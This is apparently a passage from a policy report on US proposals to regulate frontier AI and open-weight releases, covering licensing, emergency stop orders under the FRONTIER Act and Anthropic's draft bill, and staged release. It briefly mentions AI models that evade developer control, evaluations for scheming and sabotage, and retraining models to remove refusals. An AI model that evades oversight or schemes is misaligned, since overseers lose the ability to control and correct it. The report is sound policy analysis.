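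A sensible compromise would let the developer publish after a short deadline, which officials could extend once if they had found specific evidence of danger. None of the four proposals in the table contains such a rule.

### Who would influence the agency

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has repeatedly warned that the biggest companies could shape federal AI policy around their own interests, according to Biometric Update. With open weights, the particular risk is that companies selling hosted access would help write tests that their free competitors could not pass.

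Warner's bill shows how difficult this is to avoid. His Board would include experts who work for AI developers, because many of the people who know how to test these models work there. Members would have to disclose their financial interests and stay out of decisions from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". An OpenAI employee would clearly have to sit out a vote on OpenAI's own model, but the rule might not cover a vote on a general testing standard that open models tend to fail, because OpenAI's benefit would be indirect.

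Jayapal would break up the companies and put labour and public-interest representatives on their boards, to reduce each company's power over its regulator. But charter fees would fund her new authority, which would give it a financial interest in the survival of the companies it supervised.

Politicians could capture the agency as well. MacCarthy acknowledged doubts about whether the Trump administration would run a review fairly, and a licensing law would give any president a new way to punish a company. Supporters can answer that the government already intervenes without such a law. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI criticised one federal intervention against an AI company as a scramble to use powers designed for other purposes, with "no due process for the affected company". A statute could require written reasons and allow an appeal, though whether it would restrain officials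 depends on its details. The courts might object on free-speech grounds to a licence for publishing weights.

### Who would do the testing

A licensing system needs people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, but the federal government has too few of them, and parts of the science do not exist yet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods that nobody has developed. The 2025 bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to start its programme but no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News pointed out. Warner's bill would require the NSA to draw on resources provided under Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has revoked.

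The Energy Department could build on its long experience of classified research and its supercomputers, some of which are among the world's fastest. Congress could also pay for more testers. A bipartisan House draft from June would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But that money would support voluntary standards and evaluations, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

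*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes sharing the work among the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Within six months, these bodies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. Examiners would work inside the companies, as Pentagon staff already do at weapons contractors' plants. The framework suggests that people who doubt the government's ability to do this "have lost faith that we can do hard things".

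An agency would still lack precise tests for deciding whether a model exceeds a capability ceiling. The nuclear categories work partly because inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a building contains and calculate what would happen if it escaped. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for a model with a trillion weights. Until someone can, an agency would have to use rough tests or none. Rough tests might be good enough to identify a model far above the ceiling, but they would produce many disputes about models close to it.

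### Prospects in the new Congress

Lau and colleagues reported that the November elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an approval law would need at least four Republican votes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that is probably achievable for an AI bill, and names Hawley and Blackburn among the Republicans who have led on the issue.

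Overriding a presidential veto is much harder. It takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects Trump's opposition to binding rules to defeat strong bills or leave them with little effect. He thinks whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports have better chances, and perhaps "kill switches" do too. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan interest in frontier-model rules but called their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Mandatory tests without a pass mark, as in the 2025 bill, would be easier to enact than a federal licence, but the developer would still decide whether to publish.

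## The case for stop orders triggered by catastrophic risk

Under a law based on stop orders, developers would test a model, publish a safety plan and choose the release date without needing permission. The government could intervene only against a severe and imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act in the House and a draft bill from Anthropic take this approach, and an unpublished Senate draft seems to be similar.

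### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support a bill.

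The draft would have required companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Groups such as Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO immediately objected to that freeze, while two technology trade groups supported the draft (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

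The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer and must publish a report on the model no later than its release. Frontier developers must also report serious incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

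A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these plans, but the company would choose its own risk thresholds and decide whether to release a model that exceeded them.

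A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a verifier with a federal licence, who reports at least every six months on whether the company's plan and safeguards are good enough. The plan and safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they fall short, the verifier recommends corrections and the company has 14 days to respond. A bad report does not stop a release, but a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

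No such licensed verifiers exist yet, and Khan expected the groundwork for a similar system of certified assessors to take several years. The FRONTIER Act would allow for some delay by giving very large developers a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one is licensed.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things:

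- give help that is "not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The harm threshold comes from state law. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* traced the wording of Anthropic's proposal to California laws including SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. California wrote them for a planning and reporting law, where they determine which dangers a large developer must prepare for. The federal proposals also use them to determine when the government may stop a model, which is a far more serious consequence.

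The definition also affects how much a Chinese open model could help an American developer's case. The bill excludes risks from information that people can find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse its model's instructions for making a pathogen by showing that a Chinese model gives the same ones. But the clause on weapons covers only help that is "not publicly available" and doesn't rule out foundation models as a public source, so the developer could argue that the Chinese model makes the help publicly available. If a court accepted this, the bill would contain a marginal-risk test for weapons after all.

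### How an emergency order would work

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer was too small for the upper tiers. Suppose Heron 2, the imaginary model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, belongs to a very large developer that plans to publish the weights on 1 April.

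On 20 March the company's verifier concludes that Heron 2 would let beginners attack hospitals on a scale that meets the definition, and by 23 March the Secretary has the referral. On 25 March the Secretary issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The Secretary normally has to warn the company first and let it fix the problem, but can skip the warning if the danger is too close. Skipping it would usually be wise with open weights, because the company could upload them the same day it was warned.

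The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asks on 4 April, the Secretary has until 4 May to decide and must show "adequate evidence" for the order. The provisional order expires by 9 May, but the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. A final order issued on 5 May would run until 3 August. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly but would need a new finding each time.

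Until 5 May the company could go to court only with a constitutional claim. After that it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

### What the bill does about open weights

Several clauses of the FRONTIER Act apply to open weights, although the phrase does not appear in the bill. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, which clearly includes uploading its weights. It also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that had hosted a model for a year would probably have to publish a new report before releasing the weights. The security rules protect only "nonpublic" weights,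 so the sponsors must have expected some companies to publish theirs.

The most important clause for a capability ceiling lets the Secretary restrict a release "through particular means or channels of access". The Secretary could use it to impose a ceiling on a single model, Heron 2, by keeping its weights private while customers continued to use it through an API.

The FRONTIER Act, like the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, does not require testers to retrain a model before testing it, though the Under Secretary could presumably add that requirement to the assessment rules.

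### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, conceding that it was more confident about some parts than others. According to Baker Botts, the rules would apply to companies with very large models if their yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or their yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. These companies would test their models, publish summaries of the results and have at least one independent evaluator review them. The government could block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

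In October the company turned the framework into a draft bill with a narrower power to issue stop orders. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, an order would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Unlike the House bill, the draft does not cover crimes a model commits without supervision. It also leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons.

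Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and the draft would prohibit every other federal agency or officer from suspending one.

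Anthropic has an obvious interest in that arrangement. In June the Commerce Department, without going to a judge first, made it withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks. Still, a company that expected to receive such orders could instead have lobbied against any power to issue them.

In a June essay, Dario Amodei asked for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Quartz (2026). Aircraft and medicines need federal approval before sale, so those comparisons support a stricter law than the one his company drafted. The draft is closer to the rules for cars, which American manufacturers certify themselves and regulators can recall, although nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

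Amodei's principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* include a power to block unsafe models, yet The Indian Express has described Anthropic as a backer of open-weight models. The two views are compatible if most developers may publish freely and the government can use a stop order to hold back an exceptionally dangerous model.

### The Senate draft

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating a third proposal with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators were still discussing how strong the blocking power should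 be and who would test the models.

Sources told the news site Punchbowl that the senators had been close to an agreement before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold (via Newsquawk). AI labs and advocacy groups later sent Senate staff comments on the draft (Semafor). The senators do not appear to have published a text by early December.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft bill | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft |
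|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Under the framework, developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Harm that justifies a stop | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures | Not public |
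| Permitted causes | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, loss of control | Biological weapon, cyberattack, loss of control | Not public; Cruz has mentioned biological and nuclear threats |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits for large developers, plus licensed verifiers for very large ones | Registered evaluators | Under negotiation |
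| Open weights | Not named, but publishing them counts as deployment | No specific rule reported | No specific rule reported |
| State laws | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides some rules on the same subjects | Overrides state AI laws |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee; Trahan is revising it | Circulating privately | Unpublished |

### Can a danger be imminent before release?

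People usually call harm imminent when it is about to happen. But someone who downloaded a model to help make a pathogen might need a year to produce the pathogen and release it. If the law required the attack itself to be imminent, the government could not act until the weights had been public for months.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary could argue that the risk becomes impending when the company schedules the upload, however long an attack would take. The company would answer that this makes "imminent" nearly meaningless, because any sufficiently dangerous model with a release date would qualify. The Secretary's reading fits the definition better, but a court could accept either one.

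Baker Botts paraphrases Anthropic's condition as a "near-term" risk. A judge who took that literally might stop a model that criminals could use for break-ins on the first night but allow one that helps with pathogens, which could kill far more people later. For open weights, it would make more sense to ask whether the last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass. Congress could add that test to either bill in a sentence.

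Officials would also have to convince a judge in time. If the department asked on 25 March for an order against Heron 2 and the judge had not ruled by 1 April, the company could publish. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, so the deadline may be less of a problem than it looks, but the department would need its evidence ready.

### What an order could do after the upload

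If the Secretary acted on 10 April instead, the company would have to take down its download page. The order would also bind its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted with them. Hugging Face might fall into that last group if it kept hosting the company's page, but a stranger who only had a copy of the model would not.

The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, but it does not extend the order to more people. The company could not publish a retrained Heron 2 under another name, but a hobbyist with no connection to the company could.

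The publisher might get the order lifted, because the Secretary must rescind an order if lifting it would not create an imminent catastrophic risk. Once 100,000 people had downloaded Heron 2, the publisher could argue that restoring its own page would add almost nothing to the danger. This argument would get stronger as the weights spread.

### Which open developers fall below the size tests

A stop order could not apply to the first Heron, however dangerous the model was, because it falls below the limit of 10^26 operations, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, but these usually let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the limit.

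The Secretary would have the power to stop Heron 2 if a startup trained it, but might have no reason to look at the model until anyone could download it. The startup would have no auditor or verifier, and it could publish its report at the same time as the weights. The report must include any risk assessments made under the company's safety plan, but only large developers need a plan.

The House bill's revenue test widens this gap, particularly for open developers. A startup that gave its weights away could spend $3 billion on training and still avoid a large developer's duties if its revenue stayed below $50 million. Anthropic's framework is stricter on this point because it would cover the same startup, whatever its revenue, if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

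The biggest American companies that publish weights are less likely to escape coverage. Hendrix named Meta among the companies that the earlier draft's $500 million revenue test would have covered. Nvidia's revenue is far above every proposed threshold, so whether the FRONTIER Act covered it would depend on how much it spent on AI development and whether it had trained a model above the limit. It is harder to judge whether the Senate draft would cover these companies. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models, and all three mainly sell hosted access.

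The bill could accidentally cover companies that adapt open models. Its definition of a frontier model counts both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a legal-software firm that retrained Heron 2 over a weekend might have "trained" a frontier model and owe a public report on it. The firm could reasonably argue that somebody else did the training, but the bill does not settle the point.

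### Is the bar too high?

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* noted that 50 casualties or $1 billion is a high threshold, and that the law would also apply to the company proposing it. Baker Botts pointed out that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused that much harm. Even the break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted for days, fell far short of that threshold.

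Supporters can reply that the threshold applies to foreseeable harm, so a stop order can be issued before anyone dies. The FRONTIER Act also sets no minimum probability. A 1 per cent chance that a model helps someone start an outbreak that kills thousands could well be a "material" risk.

That reply does not address the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. If criminals used Heron 2 in 1,000 separate attacks that each cost a clinic $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but each attack would be far below the threshold. The Secretary could treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but probably not a series of attacks by unconnected people. Published weights are especially likely to cause this scattered harm because many people can use them independently.

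If the government could stop any model that might contribute to $10 million in damage, it could stop almost every capable model, open or closed. It would be better to keep the $1 billion threshold and count the total damage from similar attacks over a year.

Some critics think Anthropic's version of the power is too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The clearest difference is that the Commerce Department would need a judge's approval under Anthropic's draft. One safety group thought the House's June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI expert at the University of Louisville,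 called the FRONTIER Act a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

### Is the power too broad?

Many signatories of the July letter on open weights would presumably object to an emergency order because it would rest on a forecast rather than demonstrated harm. They also have reason to worry about the procedure, which would let the Secretary stop a release on a preliminary determination, choose who runs the hearing, and keep the company out of court for up to 45 days on anything but a constitutional claim. An official who wanted to punish a company could do a lot of damage in that time, particularly to a startup whose investors were waiting for its first release.

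The bill does contain limits. An order must describe the danger and state what would end it, and the Secretary must send Congress a copy within three days. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, so the FRONTIER Act might leave the government with less freedom than it has now.

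Anthropic's draft gives companies more protection, because a judge would hear the case before any order took effect. This is probably the better design for a hosted model, since a few days' delay matters less when the company can still switch the model off. The House design is safer for open weights, because an order issued after the weights are released achieves little. Congress could combine the two designs by letting the Secretary block an upload for a week or two and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

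### What the November elections changed

The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they led the Senate talks. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

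The result also gave Trahan less need to compromise. Politico reported in November that she was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require companies to file more incident reports and to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes concerns open weights or emergency orders.

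Rep. Lori Trahan's most important change concerns state law. The July text would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The July text would also seem to prevent states from requiring outside approval before a developer releases a model. Under Trahan's revision, more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California could then try to create its own release gate.

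The revision may lose Trahan support that she still needs. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said on 1 December that the industry's goal was a consistent national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A bill that let states go further would give companies much less of what they want. Trahan would also need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, and Obernolte, whom Trump has repeatedly endorsed, could have helped her find them.

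Trump's signature would be harder to get. In February his administration told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports, even though the bill, according to available reports, included no power to stop a model. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, but the bill is still in committee and, like the approval bills, will lapse in early January.

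## The case for releasing weights in stages

Under a licence or a stop order, one decision shortly before the upload determines whether an open model is released. Supporters of staged release would replace that decision with several smaller ones. The developer would let a few people use the model, then more, and would publish the weights only if the evidence gathered along the way supported it. The developer could still withdraw the model at any point before publishing the weights.

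### From hosted access to published weights

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that decision and how the company intends to treat more capable models. The company considers both the model and its "ecosystem", the people and organisations that would have to cope with any misuse. If they build better defences, a model too dangerous to publish now could become safe enough later.

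The company describes five levels of access:

1. Trusted defenders use the model through an API and fix the weaknesses it finds in their systems. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Security researchers follow a similar custom when they tell a software company about a flaw privately, so that it can release a patch before the public hears.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, without receiving the weights. The winners of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
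3. Vetted safety researchers get "white-box" access, which lets them study the model's internal workings and find out how dangerous it can become. Thinking Machines compares this to crash-testing cars.
4. The public uses a hosted version while the developer watches for misuse.
5. The developer publishes the weights.

At each point, Thinking Machines would choose "the most open option the evidence supports", and it does not promise that every model will reach the last level. But it has not settled what evidence would justify the next step, what should pause progress, or how to measure the ecosystem's readiness. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Without one, two managers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results and both claim to be following the policy.

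The Inkling decision shows more clearly what evidence the company has in mind. Inkling was well behind the best models, so the main question was whether releasing its weights would add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI, for example, tested whether the model helped with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, because anyone with the weights could do the same. These versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to open models already available to download.

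The company also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, which a comparison of scores alone could miss. The assessment was fairly thorough, but its weakness is that the baseline rises whenever a stronger open model is released.

The company skipped most of the stages when it released Inkling. Axios reported that the full weights were already on Hugging Face when the model became available for fine-tuning on Tinker, the company's customisation service. Publishing the weights immediately was consistent with the policy if the evidence supported it, but the company has yet to show how it would handle a model that failed.

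Tinker also gives Thinking Machines a commercial interest in the scheme. The company can earn money from a model that stays at the fine-tuning stage, so it can afford to delay releasing the weights. A small developer with no hosting business would have to pay for servers or find a partner before it could offer any of the first four levels.

### Tiers set by safety institutes

*Beyond the Binary*, a paper by Özcan and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes assigning each model to a tier according to its risk. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment for experimenting with a model without holding its weights. The paper also accepts that some future models may be too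 capable for any safe form of openness.

The download tier borrows a practice from medical research, where the UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, vet scientists before sharing sensitive records. The comparison is useful but limited, because a leak from just one of a hundred approved universities would have much the same effect as publishing the model's weights. Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights stay with the host, although researchers can do less with the model.

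AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would develop the thresholds and the tests. Özcan and colleagues recommend the "safety case", a method used by Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer using it might claim that a beginner could not use its model to break into a hospital's computers, even after a week of retraining. The developer would then have to supply evidence and explain why it supported the claim.

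Specialists would help the institutes decide which dangers to test for. Özcan and colleagues show why this is difficult by comparing two reports on biological misuse. The National Academies of Sciences studied specialised design tools and found that they could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own, while RAND studied general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert level in biology. An institute that consulted only one group could easily set the wrong threshold. Özcan and colleagues suggest a standing scientific board, like the one that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or a partnership with security agencies that can use classified information.

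The case for a common standard is that each company now sets its own safety thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's R1, which beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks, was free to download. Those benchmarks do not measure how much a model can help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody had tested both models against the same threshold.

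Özcan and colleagues' advice to governments is mostly about coping with misuse that release controls fail to prevent. They want security agencies to set up national incident-reporting systems and teams that detect and respond to AI-enabled attacks. The agencies would also share intelligence across borders and practise for attacks that combine hacking with other threats. Biosecurity agencies would tighten controls on sensitive databases, laboratory equipment and precursor materials. Governments would train officials and infrastructure operators to recognise what open models make possible. These measures would also help against misuse of foreign open models, which an American release rule would not cover.

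### Antitrust protection in return for open models

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, has the opposite worry, that American labs publish too little. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer wrote its October 2026 proposal, according to the institute's *New Policy Memo*. The proposal would require labs that claim protection from antitrust law to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

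This protection from Congress would be valuable to the labs because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security problems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that agreements to slow development are riskier still, because a court could see them as a plot to restrict output and existing statutes give only partial protection. In September, Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, noted that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

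A suitable model would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to existing companies' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute argues that such models exist, even if the range of them is narrow.

The paper cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. If the gap is similar for ordinary work, a lab could not meet its obligation with a year-old model, because Chinese models would already be better. It would have to publish a model only a few months old, which would probably be close to what it was still selling.

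The safety condition narrows the zone further, because a model that beats its Chinese rivals at programming may also beat them at hacking. But an American model may not need to be more capable to win customers. The Manhattan Institute says that Chinese models win largely on price, and that publishing American weights would let many hosting companies compete to offer them cheaply. A hospital might then choose an American model that was only as good as a Chinese one, because it was harder to hijack or did not come from a company subject to Beijing's laws. Such a model would add much less risk than one that was clearly stronger. Evaluators could look for such models by comparing each candidate with the best Chinese model on both ordinary work and dangerous tasks.

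### Meta's own policy

Some developers' policies already tie openness to capability. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which in 2026 replaced its policy of February 2025, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta tests a model before adding safeguards and rates its risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. If the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that have passed the company's checks. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to deploy. Publishing weights counts as deployment, and Meta must update its public report when a closed model becomes open. In practice, Meta seems to keep more models closed than these rules require. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, said in October that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security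 and performance reasons. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta kept its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, closed.

### Heron 2 under the three proposals

Suppose the developer of Heron 2, the imaginary model that breaks into a simulated company network eight times out of ten, wants to publish the weights. When testers retrain Heron 2 so that it no longer refuses requests, it succeeds nine times out of ten. The best Chinese open model succeeds five times out of ten.

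Thinking Machines would probably stop Heron 2 just before the last level. Inkling passed because people could already download comparable models, and that is not true of Heron 2. Software companies could start using Heron 2 at once to find flaws, and the public might get monitored access later. The weights could follow when defenders have fixed enough of those flaws, or when a foreign open model also reaches nine out of ten.

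Suppose a safety institute using the tiered scheme set the threshold at success in half of all attempts. Heron 2 exceeds that threshold, so the public could not download it, but credentialed researchers could if the model had clear scientific value. The first Heron, which succeeds in six out of ten attempts, would face the same restriction. A stronger Chinese release would not change either result unless the institute raised the threshold.

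The Manhattan Institute's proposal would stop Heron 2 at the independent evaluation. The model is strong enough to compete, but an evaluator would probably find it too dangerous. If the company had claimed antitrust protection, it would still have to release an open model to the public and might offer the first Heron instead. The evaluator would then have to decide whether six successes, compared with five, was a small enough addition. If the company had never claimed the protection, it could publish Heron 2 without an evaluation.

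### Who decides

Meta and Thinking Machines both judge the evidence on their own models. Outside testers can warn them, but the company that wants to publish the model makes the final decision. Safety institutes would be more independent, though the American one, CAISI, has no power to assign a model to a tier. Özcan and colleagues were unsure what direction CAISI would take under the Trump administration.

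Independent evaluators would help only if competing labs did not write the tests. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral argues that labs that set a safety threshold together can influence whether a rival's model passes. Antitrust law helps restrain that behaviour, and the Manhattan Institute's trade would loosen it. Congress could limit the problem by protecting the labs' cooperation on thefts and attacks while having someone else write the release tests.

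The trade might also lead a lab that makes its money from hosted access to prefer failing the safety test, because failure would excuse it from publishing the weights. If a model failed, the rules would need to make the lab offer a safer one instead, as Heron's developer did above.

### When a stage reveals a danger

If defenders discover in the first week that Heron 2 can shut down hospital equipment, the developer can still block the relevant requests or withdraw the model. This is the strongest argument for starting with hosted access. Downloads by approved researchers are harder to reverse, because the developer could tell the researchers to delete their copies but would have to trust them to do so.

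A period of public access without reported problems is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A criminal who knows the weights will be available in two months has good reason to wait, since the developer can monitor use of the hosted version until then. The hosted version's guardrails also stop some of the misuse the developer is trying to learn about. Public access is better at revealing accidents, because ordinary users do not hide them. Tests on a retrained model are more informative about deliberate misuse.

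### Whether defenders can use the time

Delaying a release helps protect against cyberattacks if software companies fix flaws and their customers install the fixes. Companies can sometimes fix flaws quickly. The Manhattan Institute's newsletter quotes an article by Dario Marino about serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, and how PHP's developers soon released a patch. Marino also cites research finding that the companies most at risk of attack invest too little in defence. An AI developer that counted available patches could therefore decide that the ecosystem was ready while many clinics were still running the old software.

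If Chinese open models match the closed frontier on cyber tasks within four to seven months, defenders gain little from delaying American releases longer than that. Two or three months of early access fits within this period. The same few months would help much less in biology, because vaccines and other defences can take years to develop.

The Manhattan Institute wants predictable releases so that businesses can plan around them, but a fixed calendar is a poor guide because defenders may need different amounts of time for different models. A lab could keep to a schedule by publishing whichever model was safe enough on the due date, and businesses would then know when a model was coming but not how good it would be.

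AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that precautions aimed at models burden open developers most, and that other businesses, such as cybersecurity companies and synthetic DNA suppliers, can provide much of the protection. Staged release partly meets this objection because it gives those businesses time to prepare, but the delay would still burden open developers.

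### The developer most willing to publish

A voluntary scheme works only for developers that agree to wait. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Meta published Llama 4, then its most advanced series of models, without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

Meta was more careful in 2026. Axios reported in April that Meta wanted to ensure its open models did not "add new levels of safety risk". In August it announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that Meta promised the weights "in the coming weeks", but the company did not release them until 15 October. Customers therefore had at least two months of hosted access first, much as Thinking Machines recommends. By then Meta had released version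 1.3 but had not decided whether to publish its weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

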